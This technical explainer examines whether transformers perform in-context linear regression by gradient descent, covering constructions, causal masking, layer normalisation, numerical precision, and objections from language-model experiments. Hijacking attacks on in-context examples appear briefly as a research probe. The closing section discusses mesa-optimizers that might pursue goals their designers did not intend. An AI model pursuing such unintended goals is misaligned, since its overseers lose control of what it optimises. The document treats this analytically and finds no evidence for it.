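When x and y arrive in separate tokens, as they do in text, an earlier layer has to pair them up. Proposition 3 of von Oswald and colleagues shows that one attention head can do this.

In this layout the running example has five tokens: (1, 0), 2, (1, 1), 3 and (1, 2). Token j also carries a position vector pⱼ, with a one in place j and zeros elsewhere. The head then works as follows:

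1. W_K makes each token's position vector its key.
2. W_Q shifts the position vector by one place, so the query vector of token j is pⱼ₊₁. Its dot product is 1 with the next token's key and 0 with all the others.
3. The next token's value is its content minus pⱼ. The skip connection adds this to token j, which replaces the position vector with the content.

The token for (1, 0) now also holds the label 2, as Proposition 1 requires. (The printed matrices use the same shift in W_Q and W_V, but the shifts must go in opposite directions.) Label tokens also get a copy of the token that follows them, so 2 is paired with (1, 1). These false pairs would spoil the regression, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest erasing them with a two-head layer. For text, they consider such pairs desirable because any two neighbouring tokens could be an input and its output.

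The proposition also covers softmax attention, but only if the weights are large. If one of five tokens has a score of 1 and the other four have scores of 0, the first gets a softmax weight of 0.40. Multiplying W_Q by 10 raises it to 0.9998.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a two-layer network on alternating x and y tokens. It matched one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train as a network with joined tokens. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output for each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token only. This suggests that the first layer copies the neighbouring token and the second takes the gradient step, so separate tokens require an extra layer. Training failed with linear attention in the first layer, so that layer had to use softmax attention.

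Proposition 3 copies each label into the token of the input before it. A GPT-style model can't do that, because its tokens receive information only from earlier positions. It has to copy the input into the label's token, as the constructions by Akyürek and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues do. The tokens in the normalised-descent construction hold the product yᵢxᵢ, which copying alone can't produce. The paper adds an embedding layer to compute this product from a token that joins the input and label.

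### Leaving the query out of the keys and values

Proposition 1 excludes the query from the attention sum. With W₀ = (1, 1), including it changed the prediction in the running example from 5 to −10. The query's slot starts at −W₀x_q, and a layer without the mask treats that number as a label. The layer therefore adds an extra

(2η/N) (W₀x_q) ‖x_q‖²

to the slot. This term grows with the cube of the query's length and shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

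Setting W₀ = 0 removes the term only in the first layer. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, point out that the query's slot no longer holds zero after that layer, so the query interferes with later layers. In the running example, the slot holds −5.5 after one layer. A second layer without the mask again gives a prediction of −10, whereas the correct second step gives 3.75.

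Such a stack still does gradient descent, but on a dataset that includes the query as an extra example with label zero. If the learning rate is small enough, it converges to the least-squares fit of all three points, which predicts 0.67 instead of 4. With 40 noiseless examples whose inputs have 20 normally distributed coordinates, the prediction would typically be about half the correct value.

Ahn and colleagues avoid the problem by writing a mask matrix into the attention formula, and Bai and colleagues avoid it by putting a marker in each token. The marker is closer to what a real transformer could do, because standard attention always lets a token attend to itself.

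### Causal masking

Most of the constructions let the context examples attend to each other in both directions, which Ding and colleagues call prefix attention. GPT-style models use causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For one gradient step from zero, the choice between them doesn't change the prediction, because the query comes last and the values are the labels.

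The second layer needs residuals, and now each example's residual comes from a fit to that example and the earlier ones only. There is no longer a single W. Ding and colleagues show that position j has its own implicit weights, which each layer updates by

wⱼ ← wⱼ + (η/N) Σᵢ≤ⱼ (yᵢ − wᵢ·xᵢ) xᵢ

These are the predictions for the running example with η = 1:

| Layers | Prefix attention | Causal attention |
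|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.06 | 3.75 |
| limit | 4 | 3.5 |

The causal stack gives the right answer at the third layer, but with more layers its output moves away and converges to 3.5, the value that one pass of the delta rule gave for the same examples. Ding and colleagues prove that, in general, as layers are added, the weights at each position approach those given by the delta rule when it corrects every error in full, which they call online gradient descent.

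The result therefore depends on the order of the examples. If the two examples swap places, the limit is 5 instead of 3.5, while prefix attention gives 4 either way. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that causal language models were also more sensitive to example order than prefix models on a sentiment dataset and a multiple-choice knowledge test, and suggests that the mask may be the reason.

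The causal stack's error falls slowly as examples are added. If the inputs have 16 independent coordinates, each uniform between −1 and 1, the true weights have variance one, and the labels contain no noise, each example removes on average 1/16 of the remaining squared error in the weights. That leaves a prediction error of about 0.4 after 40 examples. When Ding and colleagues ran the constructed weights on such data, the causal error stayed above 0.1, while the prefix error kept falling with every layer. Getting the causal limit below 0.01 took more than 100 examples, and even more when the inputs didn't average to zero. If the labels are noisy, the error never settles at its minimum, because every step fits the newest label completely, including its noise.

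They also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on 16-coordinate tasks with 40 examples:

| Task | Prefix | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| linear regression, one looped layer (squared error) | 0.0086 | 0.19 |
| linear regression, separate layers (squared error) | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| nonlinear regression, separate layers (squared error) | 0.00009 | 0.0029 |
| three classes, separate layers (% wrong) | 27.6 | 32.1 |

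Prefix attention did better in every comparison. But the causal network with separate layers had an error of 0.016 on linear regression, far below the 0.4 that online gradient descent would have on the same kind of data, so it was using a better method than the construction.

The causal mask doesn't rule that out, because the query comes after every example and can attend to all of them. The mask therefore doesn't limit an algorithm that updates only the query's token and leaves the context tokens unchanged. The series that von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues used to approximate the mesa layer works this way, since it repeatedly multiplies the query by a matrix built from the original inputs. The limit that Ding and colleagues found is a property of constructions that store residuals in the context tokens.

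For their last experiment, they pretrained T5, a family of language models from Google, from scratch with each kind of mask. The largest prefix model scored 39.5% on the knowledge test with five examples per prompt, compared with 30.5% for the causal model. But prefix attention could help simply because every word of the prompt can draw on the words after it, so the gap gives little evidence that the models carry out gradient descent.

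### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Most of the constructions leave it out, and adding it would erase information from a joined token. The first context example, (1, 0, 2), becomes (0, −1.22, 1.22), but so does (2, 1, 3), which has a different input and a label that breaks the rule w = (2, 1). The attention layer then receives the same vector for both examples.

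Von Oswald and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation in trained networks. A linear attention layer with normalisation in front of it could not match one gradient step, and a two-layer network with normalisation between its layers did worse than two steps. Adding heads barely helped. Von Oswald and colleagues think the averaging in normalisation destroys information about the inputs and labels. However, when the inputs were much larger than in training, the normalised networks beat gradient descent, because its fixed learning rate was then too high.

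Akyürek and colleagues keep layer normalisation and cancel its effect. They add two entries to each token: a large number N, and minus the sum of all the other entries, including N. The mean is then zero and the standard deviation depends almost entirely on N, so normalisation divides every token by nearly the same constant. The next matrix multiplies by that constant to undo the division. For the token (1, 0, 2) with N = 1,000, the added entries are 1,000 and −1,003, and the recovered token is about 0.15% too small.

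### Large weights and finite precision

That trick assumes the computer can store −1,003 exactly. Many language models are trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits and rounds −1,003 to −1,004. The mean is then off by 0.2, and the recovered token is roughly (1.2, 0.2, 2.2). A smaller N, such as 100, avoids the rounding but makes the recovered token 1.5% too small.

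Their GeLU formula for ab has the opposite problem, because it needs small inputs. Its error is 1.2% at a = b = 0.1 and 0.01% at a = b = 0.01. But the formula subtracts nearly equal numbers, so rounding the GeLU outputs to bfloat16 raises those errors to 2% and 24%, and shrinking the inputs then makes the result worse. The pair of softmax heads that approximates linear attention also subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Linear attention multiplies directly and needs neither very large nor very small weights.

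Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested the precision of trained standard softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples and five coordinates. The error fell faster with depth than it does for gradient descent, then levelled off at a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent in the same 32-bit arithmetic reaches an error about a million times lower.

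Making the labels ten times larger raised a 12-layer network's squared error by a factor of 10⁸. With a fixed number of gradient steps from zero, the error should rise by a factor of only 100, because the prediction scales with the labels.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the separate operations that gradient descent needs. Two layers could copy entries between tokens, or apply a fixed linear map, with an error of about 10⁻⁸. Multiplying entries was much harder, and eight layers only reached an error of 10⁻⁶. They also proved that a single softmax head can't square its inputs exactly.

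Linear attention can represent the multiplication exactly, but ordinary training still left an error of about 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues got close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic only after reducing the random noise in the training gradients. They also trained the network to output the result of a gradient step, which is easier to learn than the final answer. Applied repeatedly, the trained three-layer network reached an error of about 10⁻¹³.

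For in-context learning, an error of 10⁻⁸ is more than good enough, since noise in the labels would normally be far larger. The plateau matters more as evidence of how the networks compute their predictions. Exact gradient descent would keep reducing the error with every layer, so these networks weren't running it. They could still have been running an approximate version, with small errors in every layer that eventually stop further progress.

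### Gradient steps on an energy between tokens

Some papers say that attention performs gradient descent and mean something else entirely. Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026), in *YuriiFormer*, start from an interaction energy, a single number computed from all the tokens eᵢ:

E = Σᵢⱼ exp(eᵢ·eⱼ)

The gradient of E with respect to one token is, up to a constant, a sum of all the tokens weighted by the exponentials. With a suitable definition of distance between sets of tokens, the gradient is also divided by the softmax denominator. It then equals the output of a softmax head whose queries, keys and values are the tokens. The skip connection adds this output to the token, which completes a gradient step on E. The MLP also takes a gradient step, on a potential energy that treats each token separately.

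Here the tokens are the variables being optimised. There are no labelled examples, no implicit weights W and no in-context loss, and the energy is defined for any text, whether or not it contains a task. In the simplest case the step increases E, and earlier work found that this draws the tokens into clusters. In the running example, that would mix the query's token with the others, which is unrelated to fitting the labels.

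Real attention layers have their own W_K, W_Q and W_V. Zimin and colleagues treat these as learned modifications of the gradient and don't claim that a transformer consistently raises or lowers any fixed energy. This allows so much freedom that the description fits any attention weights, much as the loss −vᵀWk fits any linear attention layer.

Some researchers have used the idea to design networks. If each layer is a gradient step, a better optimisation method might give a better transformer, so they added Nesterov's momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent. With the same attention and MLP layers and about the same number of weights, the new networks predicted text better than an ordinary GPT-style model on two datasets. This supports the design, but the comparison didn't test learning from examples in a prompt.

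## What a construction shows about a trained network

Each construction proves that weights exist with which the network computes a given algorithm on every prompt of a certain kind. A claim about a trained network is about the particular weights that training produced. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi separate two hypotheses. The constructions prove only versions of the weaker hypothesis, which is that, for a given task, some weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger hypothesis is that the equivalence holds for any weights that come from pretraining on natural data, and for any well-defined task.

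An existence proof still gives us two useful things:

- **An upper bound on size.** One linear attention layer with d + 1 entries per token is enough for a gradient step, so nobody can dismiss gradient descent because a network of that size has no room for it.
- **A hypothesis precise enough to fail.** A researcher can train a layer, multiply out P W_V and W_Kᵀ W_Q, and compare the entries with the constructed ones.

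The construction doesn't prove that training finds these weights, that no other weights would work, or that A describes the network's behaviour on other prompts. Even a single layer has many weight settings that give the same predictions. If the query's label slot holds zero, the last column of W_Kᵀ W_Q and the upper rows of P W_V don't affect the prediction. Together these make up exactly half of the entries in the two products.

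Suppose W₀ = (1, 1) and we change the bottom right entry of W_Kᵀ W_Q from 0 to 1. The changed layer and the original make the same prediction on every ordinary prompt, which has a zero in the query's slot, so testing on those prompts would never reveal the change. But if the slot in the running example starts at −3, as the construction requires, the original predicts 5 and the changed layer predicts −2.5.

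### The best weights for one linear layer

Training has a reason to prefer the constructed weights if they minimise the training loss. Ahn and colleagues proved that they do for one linear attention layer, up to a preconditioner. In their Theorem 1, the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ, the true weights are standard normal, and the labels contain no noise. Among all possible weights for the layer, one preconditioned gradient step from zero gives the lowest training loss. The preconditioner has the same eigenvectors as Σ, and along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ it multiplies the gradient by

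1 / ( ((N + 1)/N) λᵢ + (1/N) Σₖ λₖ )

If Σ is the identity, every direction gets the same step size, N/(N + d + 1). With d = 5 coordinates and N = 20 examples, that is 20/26, or about 0.77.

We can check this value by hand. If w is the true rule, a step of size η from zero leaves the error w − ηwS. Its average squared length is proportional to

1 − 2η + η²(N + d + 1)/N

because S averages to the identity and S² averages to (N + d + 1)/N times the identity. The expression is smallest at η = N/(N + d + 1). A full step of 1 would be right if S were exactly the identity, but in a short prompt it isn't, so a more cautious step does better.

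When the eigenvalues differ, the optimal factors are also smaller than those from Σ⁻¹. For two coordinates with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, Σ⁻¹ would multiply the gradient by 1 and 10. The optimal factors are 0.90 and 6.25 with 20 examples, and 1.00 and 9.88 with 1,000. Ahn and colleagues compare the sum over λₖ to a regulariser that matters most in short prompts.

That theorem identifies one minimum. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) adds noise to the labels and proves that the network computes a gradient step at every minimum. For uncorrelated inputs with variance one and noise variance σ², the paper's formula for the learning rate works out to N/(N + d + 1 + σ²), so the step gets shorter as the labels get noisier.

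Their proof also shows that the layer is approximating the ridge solution, which is the best predictor for this data. Up to a constant, the training loss is the expected squared distance between the layer's implicit weights and the ridge solution. One layer can't reach the ridge solution, because that requires a matrix inverse and the layer's implicit weights are at most quadratic in the data. But the distribution of the data stays the same if we rotate the inputs or flip the sign of the true weights. Mahankali and colleagues use this symmetry to show that replacing the ridge solution in the loss with η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ changes the loss only by a constant. The layer's implicit weights can match this new target exactly, so they equal it at every minimum.

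If the inputs have covariance Σ and the true weights have covariance Σ⁻¹, the optimal preconditioner is exactly a multiple of Σ⁻¹. Every direction then contributes equally to the labels, so the optimal preconditioner scales down Σ⁻¹ by the same factor in every direction.

More surprisingly, the best linear attention layer still takes one gradient step on the linear regression loss when the labels follow certain nonlinear rules, though perhaps with a different learning rate. Mahankali and colleagues show this for labels produced by a random function f whose distribution stays the same when its inputs are rotated or its sign is changed. A neural network of any depth and width meets this condition if the weights of its first and last layers are independent standard normal numbers.

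As an extreme case, suppose f(x) is ‖x‖² or −‖x‖² with equal probability. The examples reveal the sign, so a sensible learner would predict every new label correctly. But f is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x, so the theorem gives a learning rate of zero, and the best layer predicts 0 for every query. This is still formally one step of gradient descent, but it reflects the limits of the layer rather than a good way to solve the task. Mahankali and colleagues also think the architecture is probably why the answer hardly depends on the labels.

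### Whether training gets there

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow from suitable random starting weights brings one linear attention layer to a global minimum of the training loss when the inputs are normally distributed, with any covariance. Convergence wasn't guaranteed, because the layer multiplies its weight matrices together, which makes the loss non-convex, and training could have got stuck elsewhere. According to Ahn and colleagues, this minimum has the same structure as the one in their theorem.

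Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also examined how the trained layer performs on new kinds of prompts. It still predicts well under several changes, but not when the distribution of the inputs changes, because its preconditioner depends on the covariance of the training inputs. If the layer trained on long prompts with covariance Λ, its preconditioner is close to Λ⁻¹. On a long prompt with covariance Λ′, its implicit weights then approach wΛ′Λ⁻¹ instead of w. Doubling the inputs therefore makes the predictions wrong no matter how many examples the prompt contains, whereas least squares would make no error.

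Varying the covariance between training prompts doesn't solve the problem of covariance shift for a single layer, because the layer still has only one preconditioner. In experiments, larger nonlinear transformers performed better under such shifts, especially after training on varied covariances.

### Inspecting a trained layer

The convergence theorem assumes infinitely small steps and normally distributed inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer with the Adam optimiser and a fresh batch of tasks at every step. In their main experiments, each prompt had 10 noiseless examples, whose inputs had 10 coordinates drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They compared the trained layer with one that had the constructed weights, after tuning the construction's one free number, the learning rate, on 10,000 tasks.

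The two layers had the same loss on 10,000 validation tasks, and their implicit weights agreed almost perfectly in direction and length. This held for all five random seeds.

The trained layer's agreement with the gradient step is stronger evidence than it would be if both were accurate, because shared errors have far fewer plausible explanations than shared correct answers. On data of this kind, the best single gradient step removes only about half of the expected squared error, whereas least squares can find the rule exactly from ten noiseless examples. The trained layer matched the gradient step, so it made the same large errors.

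Two further tests went beyond ordinary prompts:

- **Interpolation.** Von Oswald and colleagues corrected the scale of the trained matrices and averaged them with the constructed ones. The resulting layer had the same loss as both. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a network that does neither job well. After the scale correction, they could even see the constructed pattern in the trained matrices by eye.
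- **Shifted inputs.** They drew inputs from a wider or narrower range than in training, and separately rescaled the true weights. The trained layer, the constructed layer and their average performed equally well, and all got worse together when the inputs became too large for the learning rate.

For one linear layer, a theorem about the minimum of the training loss, a theorem about training reaching it, and direct inspection of the weights all agree. The evidence for deeper networks is less complete, and the match with the construction was also worse with softmax attention and layer normalisation. Researchers who study such networks rely much more on comparing their outputs with those of gradient descent.

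### Different algorithms with the same outputs

Comparing outputs can't identify a procedure, even if the match is perfect. There are at least two ways to get 4 in the running example. One is to find w = (2, 1) and apply it to the query. The other never computes w. It writes the query as a combination of the inputs,

(1, 2) = 2·(1, 1) − 1·(1, 0)

and combines the labels in the same way, 2·3 − 1·2 = 4. The two methods agree on every prompt that has as many independent inputs as coordinates, because they multiply the same matrices in a different order. No number of such prompts could show which one a network uses. When Garg and colleagues found that trained transformers perform about as well as least squares, they established a match in performance, and many mechanisms could produce it.

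A trained transformer can be described as doing Bayesian inference and also as running gradient descent or Newton's iteration, because these descriptions are compatible. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) treats a pretrained transformer as having learned the posterior regression function, which is the best prediction given both the prompt and the distribution of training tasks. That function is ridge regression if the true weights and the noise are normally distributed and the inputs carry no information about the weights. Bayesian inference then describes the function the network computes, and gradient descent or Newton's iteration is a method it might use to compute it.

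The algorithm a trained network resembles can also change with the network's size. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of experiments by Akyürek and colleagues, small models behaved like gradient descent and larger ones like least squares.

### Ways to separate the candidates

Intermediate layers give more information than the final prediction. If the stacked construction describes a network, the first layer should leave the residuals −0.5 and −1 in the label slots. The method that combines labels should instead produce the coefficients −1 and 2 somewhere. A probe may find residuals that the network never uses, so the next step is to change them. If −0.5 is changed to 0.5, the second layer of the gradient-descent stack must predict 4.25 instead of 3.75. A network that ignores the slot, or uses it differently, would fail this test.

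The rate at which predictions improve from layer to layer is another clue to which method a trained network uses. Fu and colleagues favored Newton's iteration over gradient descent based on this rate, but many methods can improve at the same rate.

Researchers can also look for prompts on which the candidates disagree. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) does this with hijacking attacks, which change examples in the prompt to force a chosen wrong prediction. In the running example, changing the first label from 2 to −4 raises the least squares prediction from 4 to 10 but lowers the prediction of a single gradient step from 5.5 to 2.5.

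In the paper's experiments, attacks generally transferred better from least squares to transformers than the other way round. For attacks on the labels, this asymmetry appeared only with 12 and 16 layers. If an attack works on the transformer but not on least squares, the transformer is computing something else, at least on that prompt. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* summarises work on such attacks as finding that they transfer poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, and also between transformers trained from different random seeds. Networks with the same architecture and training can apparently agree on ordinary prompts but compute different functions elsewhere, so there may be no single algorithm to find.

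Less adversarial changes to the prompt can also cause failures. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* tested a ten-dimensional nonlinear task with rescaled labels and with a wider range of inputs. It concludes that transformers can do well on prompts like those in training and still fail on such changes, in settings where classical estimators generalise exactly. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes similar failures that Hill and colleagues found in transformers they trained on least-squares problems. The networks' behaviour correlated with spectral signatures of the training distribution, which *The Illusion of Replacement* interprets as memorisation rather than an algorithm.

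That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Failure on shifted prompts rules out exact least squares, but gradient descent with a fixed learning rate also fails when the inputs get larger, and von Oswald and colleagues' trained layer failed in the same way. Rescaling the labels, as Liu and colleagues did, is a better test because it would not change the relative error of gradient descent that starts from zero.

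The results also vary between set-ups. Garg and colleagues found that in-context learning was still possible when test prompts differed from training prompts, and when the query came from a different distribution than the examples. In the experiments in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, errors were similar with and without a distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* takes the middle position that transformers learn algorithms, but the training distribution shapes those algorithms.

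### What a lower bound on depth would add

A construction gives an upper bound on the depth an algorithm needs, so each new one adds a candidate for what a trained network computes. Lower bounds would rule out algorithms that need more layers than the network has. As a small example, Mahankali and colleagues remark that one linear self-attention layer can't compute ridge regression, and the reasoning extends to deeper stacks.

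Each linear attention layer can at most triple the degree of the polynomials in its tokens. This limit, used earlier to argue against three Newton iterations per layer, also gives a lower bound on depth. Consider prompts where S is a multiple of the identity, sI. After L layers, the error in the implicit weights depends on s through a polynomial of degree at most (3ᴸ − 1)/2. The polynomial must equal 1 at s = 0, because the examples contain no information there. A standard result on Chebyshev polynomials gives the smallest error possible for such a polynomial over a range of s. If the largest s is 34 times the smallest, three layers leave an error of at least 2% on some prompt, so reaching 1% takes at least four layers, while plain gradient descent needs 79.

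The gap between 4 and 79 layers leaves room for many algorithms. If someone proved a lower bound close to 79, a network that reached this accuracy with about 79 linear layers couldn't be using a much faster method, and its accuracy would be evidence for something like gradient descent. The four-layer bound doesn't apply to standard transformers, because softmax attention and MLPs can compute functions that aren't polynomials.

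### Objections from language models

Shen and colleagues object most forcefully to the training objective. In the regression experiments, researchers trained networks on prompts made entirely of (x, y) pairs from one family of tasks, then tested them on the same family. Language models are trained to predict the next word of ordinary text, not specifically to learn from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues later answered part of this objection. They trained networks to predict each next state in a sequence and again found a combination of preconditioning and gradient descent. But the sequences came from artificial dynamical systems, so the result doesn't settle the question for text.

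Examples in a language prompt may also help a network identify a task it already knows. Eight English words with their French translations can't teach a network the French for a ninth word, which must already be stored in its weights. They only show that the task is translation. Shen and colleagues suspect that language models often recognise a task this way and then rely on prior knowledge. The best reply is that gradient descent on learned features can include prior knowledge. If one feature of a word already represents its translation, a step on a few examples can be enough to select that feature. This makes the gradient descent hypothesis more plausible for language, but also harder to test, since nobody knows in advance what the features are.

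Shen and colleagues' argument from weight sparsity is weaker. If the input and the label each had 4,096 entries, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed W_K and W_Q would be zero, as would about 75% of those in W_V. They counted near-zero weights in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and found a much smaller share than this. But the construction doesn't need zeros. Only the products of the matrices matter, so rotating W_K and W_Q together can fill their columns for x with nonzero numbers. Changing the coordinates of the tokens can fill the other columns too. A fairer test would use a property that these changes preserve, such as the rank of W_Kᵀ W_Q.

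They also ask how a network could arrive at P = (η/N) I when N, the number of examples, varies between prompts and the expression is infinite for N = 0. Softmax attention handles a varying N by dividing by a sum over the examples. When N = 0, the attention sum is empty, so any finite P gives the same result.

Over a stretch of training, the open language model GPT-J hardly changed in its ability to learn a news-classification task from examples, while its weights kept changing. Shen and colleagues conclude, correctly, that proving equivalence to gradient descent for one choice of weights isn't enough. But this observation isn't evidence against gradient descent either, because many different weights implement the same step.

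### Does the order of the examples matter?

A gradient averaged over all the examples doesn't depend on their order, but a language model's output does. Shen and colleagues treat this as evidence against any equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of the news task in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied far more than those of a model finetuned on the same examples.

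The natural reply is that gradient descent can also depend on the order of the examples if it takes one step per example. Deutch, Magar and colleagues point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that Dai and colleagues had already finetuned this way. Ding and colleagues showed that causal masking also makes the stacked construction depend on order. Shen and colleagues anticipated this reply and also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, but in-context learning was much more sensitive to order than either.

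Their comparison depends on the learning rate, however. For the running example, one pass of stochastic gradient descent with learning rate β predicts

- 11β − 6β² if x₁ comes first
- 11β − 3β² if x₂ comes first

The two predictions differ by 3β². They are 1.04 and 1.07 when β = 0.1, and 5 and 8 when β = 1. Low sensitivity to order at the learning rates people use for finetuning therefore doesn't rule out a sequential method that takes larger steps inside the forward pass. Order sensitivity is a good argument against full-batch descent but a much weaker argument against gradient descent in general.

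### Which weights is the gradient for?

Shen and colleagues also finetuned LLaMA-7B and compared its outputs with those from in-context learning. They finetuned either the whole model or, as a stand-in for the implicit model, only W_V in one middle or one deep layer. In-context learning usually did better than finetuning. On the news task, whole-model finetuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and 0.69 with 512.

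This is evidence against the idea that in-context learning resembles finetuning the network. It is weak evidence against the constructions, in which the update to the implicit weights exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all possible sub-models, but if a trained network works as the constructions do, even a complete search of its weights wouldn't find the update.

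Deutch and colleagues make the same distinction. They challenge Dai and colleagues' claim that a language model in effect finetunes itself, and first show that its main similarity score is unreliable. The score compares the change in an attention output from adding examples to the prompt with the change from finetuning, but it rescales the outputs to length 1 before subtracting. Let z be the original output, with length 1, and let r and r′ be unrelated random vectors, each with squared length 3 and orthogonal to z and to each other. Adding r to z in one case and r′ in the other gives two new outputs of length 2, so the changes after rescaling are (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. These have a cosine similarity of ¼ because they share the term −z/2, even though r and r′ are unrelated.

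Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement without the rescaling on the smaller of Dai and colleagues' two models, and the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102. On four of five datasets, an untrained network matched or beat the trained one.

They also identify a structural mismatch between finetuning and a forward pass. During finetuning, the update to a layer depends on the layers above it, through backpropagation. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Their modified gradient descent, which trains each layer on its own prediction of the next word, raised the average similarity to 0.167, which is still low. The constructions avoid this problem because their inner model is so simple that its gradient depends only on inputs and residuals, which are already in the tokens.

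### Was GD++ fitted after the fact?

A sceptic could suspect that von Oswald and colleagues kept adjusting GD++ until it matched their trained networks, especially because five separate layers needed ten fitted numbers.

Ahn and colleagues give the best answer. They studied critical points of the training loss and found weights of the same form as the construction, without fitting anything to a trained network.

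Single layers never learned GD++, even though it works better, because its extra operation only changes the inputs that later layers receive. In a single-layer network, the operation can't affect the prediction, so learning it wouldn't reduce the training loss.

### The term "mesa-optimizer"

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimizers, a term from AI safety. The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes two opposite reactions. One reader, davidad, called the result strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another, nostalgebraist, thought the label was empty unless the network can adapt to a different objective, because any program maximises some function if we choose the function to suit it. The constructions support a position between these two. The inner loss measures error on the prompt's examples and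 the forward pass reduces it step by step, so the label isn't empty. But the weights and the layout of the tokens fix that loss. A layer built for squared error can't switch to absolute error in response to a prompt, and even the networks that choose between regression methods are limited to those stored in their weights. Calling these networks mesa-optimizers therefore adds a claim about mechanism, that they search for a good predictor while processing the prompt. AI-safety researchers worry about mesa-optimizers mainly because such a network might pursue goals that its designers didn't intend. The constructions provide no evidence about goals that extend beyond the prompt, since they optimise only the fit to its examples.
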